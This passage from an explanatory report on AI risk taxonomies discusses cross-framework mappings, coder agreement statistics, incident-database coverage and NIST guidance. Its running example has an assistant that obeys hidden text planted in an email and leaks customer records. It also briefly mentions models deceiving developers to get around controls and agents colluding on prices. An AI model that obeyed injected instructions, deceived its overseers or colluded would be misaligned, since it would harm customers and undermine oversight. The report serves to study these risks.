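Companies disagree about which risk areas their frameworks should cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. AIR 2024 leaves out all such frameworks because they guide decisions about releasing a model instead of listing the uses that a company legally prohibits. A reader who relied on AIR 2024 alone would miss the documents in which developers describe the dangers they consider most serious.

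### How people translate between lists

An organisation that answers to several of these bodies needs a mapping, a table that links entries on one list to entries on another. IBM has built software around this idea. Its AI Risk Atlas, described in *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), groups risks by where they originate. The original four groups were input, inference (the stage at which the model processes a request), output and non-technical, and IBM later added a fifth for agents. The travel agency's leak could go under inference, because of the hidden text, or under output, because of the addresses.

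A companion tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, connects this list to others. According to IBM's *Concepts*, these include AILuminate, AIR 2024, the OWASP list for language-model applications, NIST's framework and the MIT repository. The tool is now called AI Atlas Nexus. Mappings work roughly as follows:

1. Someone compares the definitions of two entries.
2. They record the relation between them in a standard table format. The entries may be equivalent or merely close, or one may be broader than the other.
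3. Software loads the table into a knowledge graph, a database of linked items.
4. A user who selects a risk can then see related entries, tests and safeguards.

The user can also start from a description of a product. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which a language model suggests the risks that apply and the user reviews them. The online demonstration had received more than 5,700 visits, but the only evidence of its value was informal feedback, which the paper calls positive. Neither the visits nor the feedback shows whether the suggested risks or the mappings were right.

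Mappings work better when they separate the parts of an event. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis first developed the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) to do this while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. An ontology is a set of concepts, and of permitted relations between them, that a computer can process. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe the current version, which has 56 kinds of concept. The travel agency's leak might look like this:

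| AIRO concept | In the travel agency's case | Lists with a close entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | A stranger plants hidden text in an email | MITRE ATLAS |
| Vulnerability | The assistant obeys text in emails and can send records without approval | OWASP |
| Consequence | Customer data reaches the stranger | AILuminate, AIR 2024, NIST |
| Impact | A burglar learns which homes are empty | EU code, if the effects were large enough |
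| Risk control | An employee approves messages that contain customer data | MITRE ATLAS, under mitigations |

Much of the disagreement between lists disappears in this form, because the lists describe different parts of one event. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies 402 more specific terms, including 44 sources of risk and 118 purposes for which people use AI. It has only four terms for consequences and five for impacts, so it can describe how a system works more precisely than how it harms people. Both resources are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared set of terms from a community group at the web standards body W3C. They cover AI systems under the Act but not the separate process for managing risks from general-purpose models, so they would need additions to represent the EU code fully.

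### What a mapping loses

The most common loss is a difference in meaning. IBM's page on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, lists "overreliance" from an earlier OWASP edition as a related risk. The two are connected but need different fixes, as with the furniture shop's invented refund policy. OWASP has since replaced "overreliance" with "misinformation", so the link also needs updating.

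The auditing firm Eticas tries to limit this problem by grading how closely its risks match those in other frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) maps 70 risks to 18 frameworks. It links the leakage of personal data to seven of them. Four of these links are exact matches, two are close, and one is to a narrower rule in the AI Act about attacks on confidentiality. Even the exact matches deserve some suspicion, because one is to MIT's category for compromised privacy, which also covers AI that correctly infers private facts without any leak.

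The web standard that Eticas uses for its links does not let a computer chain close matches automatically, because small differences can add up. If an entry in list A is close to one in list B, and that one is close to an entry in list C, the entries in A and C may still have little in common.

The list a mapping starts from also matters. Someone who looks up each of their own categories in NIST's profile won't notice a NIST risk missing from their own list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore started from NIST's 12 areas. Their taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly. It missed intellectual property, which they reported as a gap instead of claiming a weak match.

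Some differences come from the documents' legal status rather than their definitions. Dhiman compares the AI Act with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Act is binding law, NIST's framework is voluntary advice, and an organisation can be certified under the ISO standard. A table that puts a legal duty next to a voluntary control may lead a manager to think that one satisfies the other.

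The documents also use "risk" in different senses. Under the Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a fixed list, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Answering a travel agency's email is probably not on it, however often the assistant leaks data. NIST would have the agency estimate how likely and how serious a leak is in its own circumstances. ISO's general definition is broader still and includes good outcomes as well as bad, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out. A mapping can place all three under "risk", but an assessment made for one may not cover what another requires.

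### One shared list or several

The main arguments for a single list are that it would reduce duplicated work and make audits easier to compare. Dhiman describes organisations in which the security, engineering and legal teams each keep their own inventory of AI systems and register of risks. At the travel agency, all three teams could record the same leak without agreeing who should fix it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that regulators cannot easily compare audits from different firms, and that clients cannot tell how much an audit covers.

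But two auditors could both report on "leakage of personal data" and reach opposite conclusions if they used different tests or pass marks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate their method with published tests of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses. It revealed none when the testers just asked for them. After they showed it one example of a disclosure, it revealed addresses in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. To compare two audits, a regulator would need to know the test and pass mark used in each, as well as the risk category. Eticas publishes these details for a worked example but keeps most of them private, as part of the expertise it sells.

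A single list would also have to serve people with different needs. Galdon Clavell and colleagues themselves conclude that no one taxonomy suits research, development, policy and auditing. An engineer who has to check the travel agency's assistant by Friday can use a list of ten weaknesses but not one of 314 prohibitions. Somebody would also have to decide which governments' rules to include. Chinese regulations name "subverting state power" as a risk, and AIR 2024 treats some of the resulting restrictions as censorship. A global list that included every government's concerns would add that category to tests everywhere, while one that left it out would be less useful to a company operating in China.

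Separate lists also give some protection against shared blind spots, but only if somebody uses more than one. AILuminate's privacy prompts would probably miss the hidden text in the agency's email, but a tester working from OWASP's list would look for it.

The stronger case is for sharing the facts about the leak and keeping the risk lists separate. If the agency records the threat, the weakness, the disclosure and the effect on customers separately, each team can sort them under its own headings without investigating the leak again. The agency would still need separate assessments wherever the law, a standard and a customer's contract set different tests.

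## Do different people put the same risk in the same category?

Suppose the furniture shop has 100 complaints about its chatbot, and two teams sort them separately. Each team files 50 under "false information" and 50 under "overreliance", so their totals match. But they agree on only 80 of the complaints. The other 20 include ten that only the first team calls false information and ten that only the second team does. If the shop then hires an auditor to look into false information, ten of the 50 complaints the auditor reads will depend on which team prepared the file.

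When people's disagreements about how to categorize risks run mostly in one direction, their totals for each category differ too, so a regulator comparing two companies could mistake a difference in classification for a difference in safety. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has a related problem. It hosts several taxonomies, some based on cause and others on harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the full database (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

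### Cohen's kappa

The share of cases on which two people agree is a misleading measure, because they would agree on some by luck. If both teams had tossed a coin for each complaint, they would have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two teams' shares for each category and adding the results gives the chance agreement, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The teams agreed on 80%, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is 60% of the way from chance agreement (κ = 0) to perfect agreement (κ = 1). By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", but whether a given value is good enough depends on how people will use the labels.

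Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 incident records with 32 kinds of response, such as lawsuits and product withdrawals. For one category, conflict of interest protections, they agreed on 97% of the records, almost always because both left the label off. One person used it three times and the other eight times, and they used it on the same record only once. Chance alone would have produced 96.4% agreement, so κ was 0.17.

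Over all 32 categories κ was 0.76, but the two annotators chose exactly the same labels for only 27% of the records. Each record could have up to five labels, so they had many chances to differ. For court and police action κ was 0.91, so a count of those cases is fairly reliable, but a complete description of any single case is much less reliable. The annotators saw only the category names, not the definitions, which probably made some categories harder to apply.

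### Tests of the MIT categories

The MIT Repository has not yet been tested with independent coders. The closest substitute is in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4o to sort the Repository's risks into its seven domains, given the domains' definitions. GPT-4o chose the same domain as the human coders for 83% of the risks.

The model's macro F1 score was 81%. For each domain, F1 combines the share of the risks the model put in that domain that belonged there with the share of the risks belonging there that the model found. "Macro" means that every domain counts equally in the average, however few risks it contains. Neither the F1 score nor the 83% figure is corrected for chance agreement. If chance agreement were about 20%, which is plausible with seven domains, 83% would correspond to a κ of about 0.79.

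The mismatches were concentrated where domains overlap. When the model's label differed from the human coders' label, it was most often malicious actors and misuse (32 risks), misinformation (26) or AI system safety (22). One risk was that people might use an ideal system for a purpose its creators never intended. The Repository lists this under AI system safety, while the model labelled it misuse. Another entry mentioned false information, discrimination and privacy leaks, so any single label would leave out two of them. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these mismatches were not really errors. They are probably right, but then two human teams would be likely to label the same entries differently too.

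Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used the finer level of 24 subdomains to classify 9,001 incidents. Their two coders were also language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus coded every incident from a written codebook and had to give a supporting quotation for each label. Sonnet independently coded a fixed 10% sample. The ranges below are from three runs:

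| What the coders had to identify | κ |
| --- | --- |
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who was harmed | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (capability, human interaction or systemic impact) | 0.73–0.80 |
| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who deployed it | 0.66–0.84 |

The coders agreed more on the type of risk, which had 24 options, than on who was harmed, which had only five. One likely reason is that an incident can harm a person, a group and society at once, so the coder has to decide which matters most.

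Human coders seem to find it harder to classify how a system failed than what harm followed. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people separately coded 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system failed. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. On average, they matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the real-world harm and for the source of the risk, but 67.3% for the failure mode, where the categories are closer in meaning. This matters for toolkits because a team choosing a fix usually needs to know how the system failed.

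### Lists of harmful outputs

Some of the best evidence about human graders comes from Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. The two work at Cisco, and they wrote a very detailed definition for each category (the one for harassment is over 300 lines long). Three people and three language models from different companies used these to judge whether the user in each of 392 test conversations was seeking that kind of harm. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the three were not unanimous:

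| Category | Three people | Three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Nonviolent crime is a very broad category that includes copyright infringement, drug manufacturing and cybercrime. People often put conversations about these crimes in a related category, such as financial harm, as if they could choose only one, although the rules allowed several. They also reacted to alarming language without applying the rules, for example by flagging death threats that had no identifiable target. The figure for hate speech may be low partly because there were few cases to disagree about, since the test set had no hate speech category of its own. These figures also do not correct for chance.

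Most published lists define a category in only a sentence or two. Berlin and Swanda had one model apply six definitions of nonviolent crime, including AILuminate's and Llama Guard's, to the same conversations. The verdicts from any two definitions differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. Two audits that define a category differently can therefore be as hard to compare as two that use different tests or pass marks.

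Other tests with people give mixed results. *BabelSafe* (2026) set ten annotators an easier task, giving them the category and the rule and asking only whether each item broke it. Their answers matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had written, 81.6% of the time, but only 72.6% of the time for replies that the researchers had deliberately placed near the boundary. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports a version of κ for larger groups of 0.74 and 0.80 among people labelling sentences from models' written reasoning. Those people had passed a screening test that stressed telling similar labels apart, so a company using untrained reviewers would probably see less agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared human annotators with a model judge on prompts from South Asia and found a κ of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

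All of these annotators judged existing text, whereas a team using a toolkit before launch has to imagine the harm first. *LITMUS* (2026) links low agreement on that task to people's subjective judgement and social position.

### A perfect score from 20 cases

A small test can make a taxonomy look better than it is. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts AI system failures into six classes. To test the classes, an engineer from another company labelled 20 incidents using only the class definitions and incident descriptions. The engineer and Bajaj agreed on all 20 (κ = 1.00), which Bajaj calls strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous.

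It is weaker than it sounds. If the two would really disagree on 5% of all incidents, they would still have a 36% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). The usual way to find the highest plausible rate of disagreement, p, is to ask when a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14%

At that rate, κ would be about 0.82, which is good but far from perfect. A run of 100 agreements would lower the limit to about 3%.

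The engineer found four of the 20 cases ambiguous and still chose the same class as Bajaj, which is encouraging. However, the engineer had written a closely related paper that Bajaj cites, a connection Bajaj discloses, so the two may think about failures in similar ways. The sample also covered only five of the six classes, because Bajaj had no real incidents for the sixth.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate of κ is. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a κ of 0.89 from 31 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

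### Checking for missing and duplicate categories

One way to look for missing categories is to let labels emerge freely and see whether any fall outside the scheme. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did this for ten categories of AI risk that they use to analyse British companies' annual reports:

1. They gave a language model 100 passages about AI risk and had it invent its own labels, without seeing the ten categories. It succeeded with 96.
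2. This produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates.
3. The researchers merged the labels by hand into eight themes.
4. They compared the themes with the ten categories. Six matched directly. The other two, data governance and model ethics, seemed closest to the categories for regulatory and reputational risk.

They concluded that the scheme had no major gap for this sample. That conclusion depends on the last two steps, since a different team might have given data governance its own category. Four of the ten categories, including national security, never came up, so the check could not test them.

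Coders may also label the same risk differently, even when the taxonomy has a place for every risk. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's choices among the ten categories with a human annotator's and found an average Jaccard index of only 0.33. This index divides the number of labels that both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. For example, if the person chooses "cybersecurity" and the model chooses "cybersecurity", "regulatory" and "reputational", the index is one third. Jaworski and Sutton think much of the gap arose because the model added valid labels that the person had left out. They had only one human annotator, so they could not measure how much two people would have differed.

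*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 entries, with an "out of scope" option for incidents that fit none of them. It also identified which pairs of entries the models disagreed about, so the list's editors can see which definitions to clarify.

Researchers can look for duplicate categories by measuring how much their definitions overlap. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a risk taxonomy of AI agents at work, which has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. The researchers first compared vocabulary, giving more weight to distinctive words. The average similarity between categories was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By a simpler count of shared words, 99.9% of the pairs of subcategories fell below the researchers' threshold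 of 0.30. Because different words can mean much the same thing, such as "skill erosion" and "deskilling", they also used a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average similarity in meaning was 0.24.

An average can hide one pair of near-duplicates among many distinct ones. More importantly, two very different definitions can fit the same event. "False information" and "overreliance" share little vocabulary and mean different things, but both fit the case of the customer who lost $900 on her sofa. The check can find redundant headings, but it doesn't show whether people can choose between the rest.

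### Agreement that misses the point

La Malfa and colleagues also had 26 workers sort cases involving AI agents. Using the MIT domains, the workers put 52% of the cases under one heading, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Two teams that filed every case there would agree completely but learn almost nothing, and κ could not be calculated because chance agreement would be 100%. For a case in which an agent prescribed the wrong medication, one worker, a family doctor, felt that the MIT heading emphasised the technical failure instead of the danger to patients.

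Testers can also agree that a reply is dangerous but record it under the wrong hazard. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's grading assumes an unsafe reply belongs to the same hazard as its prompt. If a reply to a defamation prompt defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime, the defamation score gets worse and the nonviolent crime score does not change.

Language models may agree with each other because they have learned the same mistakes. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a definition is clear. Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models as coders, so the comparison with a human coder is more reassuring than the agreement between the models. Opus and the human reached a κ of 0.92 across all the labels, but on only 100 incidents, or about four for each of the 24 types of risk.

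Using models from different companies reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the models learn from much of the same text. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found recurring mistakes by the people. Their review could not have caught mistakes that the people and the models both made.

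## Do the listed risks match the harms that occur?

To find out whether a list leaves out harms that matter, researchers compare it with records of what has already gone wrong. This is a coverage test, and it usually has four steps:

1. Collect recorded incidents.
2. Sort them into the categories of a taxonomy.
3. Sort the risks that somebody had listed, such as a developer or a company, into the same categories.
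4. Compare the two.

The last step can measure presence (whether the list has any entry for a kind of harm) or emphasis (how much of the list is about it). Suppose 30 of 100 recorded incidents with pharmacy chatbots involve a wrong dose. A list of 50 risks with one entry for wrong doses covers all 30 incidents, although that entry is only 2% of the list. A low percentage may mean that the author hardly thought about doses, or that one entry was enough.

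### Where incident records come from

Researchers who run these tests rely on public collections of incidents, which are drawn mostly from news reports. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), where volunteer editors review it and group reports about the same event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the AIID accepts alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD's monitor follows reputable news outlets, groups their articles, and covers both incidents and hazards.

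*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. It filtered about 683 million news items for AI terms, then used a language model to pick out articles about specific events. A second model decided which articles described the same event. This grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, compared with 869 in the AIID in January 2025.

The larger number may be too high. On a test set of 351 known incidents, the software produced 476, partly because it counted some events more than once. If it overcounted at the same rate everywhere, the true total would be nearer 40,000. A looser rule for merging articles merged too many, putting more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident".

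### What developers list on model cards

A model card is a short document, published with a model, that states the model's uses, limits and risks. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, limitations or misuse, down from 17% in a 2022 snapshot. Of those sections, 52,983 still contained the template's request to fill in the risks, and only 9,668 cards (2.1% of the total) described any risks.

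The team used GPT-4o to extract the risks and removed duplicates, leaving 2,863 entries in their AI Model Risk Catalog. Some entries are precise enough to test, such as a failure on texts longer than 128 tokens (the small chunks a model divides text into), while others are as vague as "makes mistakes".

Rao and colleagues then compared developers' model cards, the 967 risks that the MIT Repository had collected from research and industry frameworks, and the 869 incidents in the AIID.

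| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% for this and the next domain together | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
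| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failure, developers' two main concerns, account for about half of the recorded incidents, so the attention developers give them is reasonable. The biggest gap is in misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developer of one text-to-video model had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a scam like this but doesn't describe the harm to prevent.

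Some of the gap may arise because human coders labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents and the developers' risks. In the earlier test on the Repository, GPT-4o's misuse labels were mismatched on 32 entries, about 3% of the total. That could explain part of the five-point difference between researchers and incidents, but not the 18-point difference between developers and incidents, since GPT-4o labelled both.

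The developers' percentages also include repeated warnings, because Rao and colleagues wanted to capture how often developers raise each risk and so counted all 37,401 mentions, including copies. When someone adapts a popular model and copies its card, the same warning about bias counts again, so the 44% for discrimination and toxicity partly reflects copying. An incident counts only once, however many newspapers report it.

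More fundamentally, the cards and the incidents mostly concern different systems. In one incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and the developer of a language model had no reason to list that risk. The comparison therefore shows what developers as a group emphasise, but not whether any of them overlooked a risk of their own model.

The data are also ageing. The Repository has grown considerably since then, and developers' habits were already changing when the team collected the cards. Misuse had quadrupled as a share of the risks developers listed since 2022, to 4%.

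### What companies tell investors

A fairer test compares a company's list of risks with that company's own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues did this using the reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Companies must describe their "material" risks in these reports, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements.

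Their 9,001 incidents came from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, and ran from January 2016 to September 2026. The team also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved, and sorted the disclosed risks into the same 24 MIT subdomains as the incidents. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the event:

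| | Company listed the risk type afterwards | Company did not list it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Had listed it before the incident** | 845 | 7 |
| **Had not listed it before** | 99 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company never listed the type of risk. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed no matching risk before or after. Alphabet had already listed the type of risk involved in another incident that month, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

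Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, false information and security weaknesses. They did so for 2% of social system harms, which are damage to the information the public shares, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

This pattern is to be expected from a rule written for investors. A person hurt in a crash can sue the carmaker, and a regulator can order a recall, so the injury costs shareholders money. Tesla had listed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. When disinformation damages a country's politics, hardly anyone can show a personal loss and claim compensation from the company, so the harm may be enormous without ever becoming a financial risk the company has to report.

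Liability also helps to explain why companies never disclosed the risk type for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, even though these are crimes with identifiable victims. In most of these cases a user or another outsider had misused the system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the platform's investors rarely bear the losses.

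Company size probably matters too. Amazon had listed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. An injury in one warehouse is serious for the worker, but its cost is tiny relative to Amazon's revenue. A risk's absence from a filing is therefore weak evidence that the company's engineers were unaware of it, since they may have had it on an internal list that investors never see.

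Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the gap between system failures and social harms could arise just because some companies list more risks than others. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had listed the risk in advance for an average of 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap also appeared when the team examined Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft separately.

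The overall figure of one half is less firm because it depends on what counts as a match. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to cover its Bing chatbot's made-up answers. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, the filing described the relevant kind of harm in 89, but nearly half of those descriptions were as general as Microsoft's. A stricter standard would leave more than half of the incidents undisclosed. A looser standard that uses only the seven MIT domains lowers the undisclosed share to 42%. It also lowers the share for social system harms from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about damage to public debate.

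Coverage has improved quickly. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 68% of incidents in 2022 but for only 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of social system harms barely improved, with 99% undisclosed before 2024 and 96% since. Companies also seem to have learned little from their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began to list a new type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Of the same 972 additions, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, so many companies apparently expanded their lists because AI had become a general concern.

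### What other lists rarely mention

Slattery and colleagues found that the average published framework covers 8 of their 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only two documents (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention multi-agent risks. Incident records could eventually show whether the neglect of multi-agent risks matters, for example if trading agents amplify each other's mistakes and disrupt a market. Those records are little help with AI welfare, because there is no accepted way to tell whether an AI system has suffered.

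La Malfa and colleagues looked for risks of AI agents at work that existing classifications omit. They had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, then added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents. They derived 15 risk categories from this material and compared them with ten established classifications, including AIR 2024 and the MIT taxonomy.

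Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, and seven fully covered physical risks. None fully covered operational failures, which eight left out entirely, or strategic failures, which seven left out entirely. Only two fully covered "erroneous actions", in which an agent misreads data, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. This was the largest category in the new taxonomy, with 31% of the generated scenarios. Only two fully covered manipulation by the agent itself. The others either treated deception as something people do with AI or left it out.

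These gaps mean different things. A halted production line is mainly a loss to the business, so a classification written to protect the public may reasonably leave it out. Most of the older lists had a general entry for inaccurate models that could cover erroneous actions, but La Malfa and colleagues judged it too broad. An engineer choosing tests for an agent would probably agree, but someone counting types of harm might not.

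The comparison started from the new taxonomy, so it could not show what that taxonomy lacked. The 31% figure is based on what a language model wrote when asked to imagine risks, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading such figures as estimates of how often anything happens in real workplaces.

### What news reports leave out

An incident enters these databases only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that media coverage favours large companies from English-speaking countries. RiskNet is skewed differently because two thirds of its event reports come from one licensed collection of negative AI news from China.

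The answer can depend heavily on the database. In the AIID data that Rao and colleagues used, fraud and disinformation account for nearly all of the misuse, so cyberattacks and weapons make up at most about 1% of incidents. In RiskNet, they make up 18%. A list with little coverage of cyberattacks would therefore seem reasonable when compared with the AIID data but badly incomplete when compared with RiskNet. Some of the difference between the databases may be real, because RiskNet's data run to the end of 2025. Some is probably labelling error, because the model that assigned RiskNet's subdomains had a macro F1 score of only 37% on test cases.

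Matching incidents to companies filters the record again. Misuse makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, but only 8% of the 1,901 they could match. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records did not identify any company that had provided or deployed the system. The study also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI alone had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

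Slow harms are particularly hard to record because they don't happen on a specific date. La Malfa and colleagues put 21% of their scenarios under "capability erosion", mostly cases in which workers gradually stop questioning or checking what an agent produces. The news wouldn't report one accountant failing to check a spreadsheet one morning. Other harms stay hidden from the victim. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that software made the decision.

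Another gap is near misses, which are events that almost cause harm. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, no widely adopted system does this for AI. The AIID accepts near misses but includes only those that someone reports.

Finally, the databases cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened, and its absence is limited evidence that the risk is low. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening each year would still have a 35% chance of not happening in ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the catastrophe depends on abilities that AI systems have only just acquired, the earlier years provide almost no evidence about how likely it is.

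### Foresight or error

A listed risk that is missing from incident records may be a correct prediction or a mistake. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks researchers list and 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' emphasis forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. That is plausible, but the percentages could be the same if researchers had exaggerated these risks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of past incidents as an unsolved problem.

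A useful starting point is to estimate how likely the harm would be to show up in the record. Let *d* be the chance that the databases would already contain a case if the risk were real. If they contain none, and an imaginary risk would never produce a record, then:

odds that the risk is real = earlier odds × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a reviewer gives each of two listed risks a 50% chance of being real, and *d* is the chance that a real harm would be recorded. The first risk is that a delivery robot used in hundreds of cities knocks people over. Witnesses would film that, so *d* might be 0.9, and an empty record would lower the probability that the risk is real from 50% to about 9%. The second is that AI agents make accountants worse at spotting errors. News reports would rarely reveal this, so *d* might be 0.05, and an empty record would lower the probability only to about 49%. These values of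 *d* are guesses, but stating them shows which empty categories are strong evidence against a risk.

For risks with a low *d*, researchers need evidence from sources other than the news. They could ask accountants who have used an agent for two years to find errors without its help, and compare their results with those of similar accountants who have never used one. If the two groups did equally well, that would be some evidence against the warning. Bank records and police complaints would probably give a fuller count of fraud than newspapers do.

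Assessing catastrophic risks requires looking for early signs. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. Over time, reports like those SB 53 requires could show whether the steps that would lead to a loss of control are becoming more common. They would be better evidence than an empty category in the AIID, though they would leave out any deception the developer failed to detect.

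Authors can also make their lists easier to check by dating them and stating what would have to happen before each risk became real. For example, "Once most sellers in a market use pricing agents, prices will rise without any agreement between the sellers" is easier to refute than "Agents will collude on prices." Allmendinger and colleagues could judge companies' foresight because the filings were dated, which let the team compare each one with later incidents.

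A recorded harm that is missing from the list is easier to judge because it has already happened. It counts as an oversight if the list was supposed to cover that kind of system and the harm was foreseeable when the author wrote the list. La Malfa and colleagues found such a case in their own work. None of the 8,356 scenarios their language model generated fell under geopolitical and security risks, and they added that category only because they needed it to classify real incidents.

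## What does guidance for developers ask a team to do?

A list of risks does not tell a team what to do about them. That is the job of developer guidance, and most of it has much the same eight steps. For a government department that wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about benefits, they might go like this:

1. **State the use and the people affected.** The assistant explains who can claim which payment. Its mistakes affect claimants, and also the advisers who have to sort them out.
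2. **Identify the risks.** The assistant might tell an eligible person that they cannot claim.
3. **Rate them.** How often would that happen, and how much would the person lose?
4. **Choose mitigations.** An adviser could take over the doubtful cases.
5. **Test.** Does the assistant recognise which cases are doubtful?
6. **Document.** The team records the assistant's limits and who decided what.
7. **Decide on release.** Somebody has to be able to say no.
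8. **Monitor.** Benefit rates change in April, so an answer that was right in March may be wrong a month later.

### NIST's four functions

The usual reference is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It groups the work into four functions. "Map" covers identifying the use, the people affected and the risks, with a first estimate of how likely and serious each risk is. "Measure" covers testing and tracking. "Manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first, what to do about them and whether to go ahead. "Govern" covers policies, training and responsibilities, and applies throughout, while the other three apply to a particular system at particular stages.

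In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) counts 72 items under these functions. Most describe a result without specifying the method, for example that the organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements for AI. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two departments could both follow the framework and release assistants with very different error rates.

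NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would probably change the risks that teams look for more than the steps they follow. NIST also publishes "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular settings, such as generative AI. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

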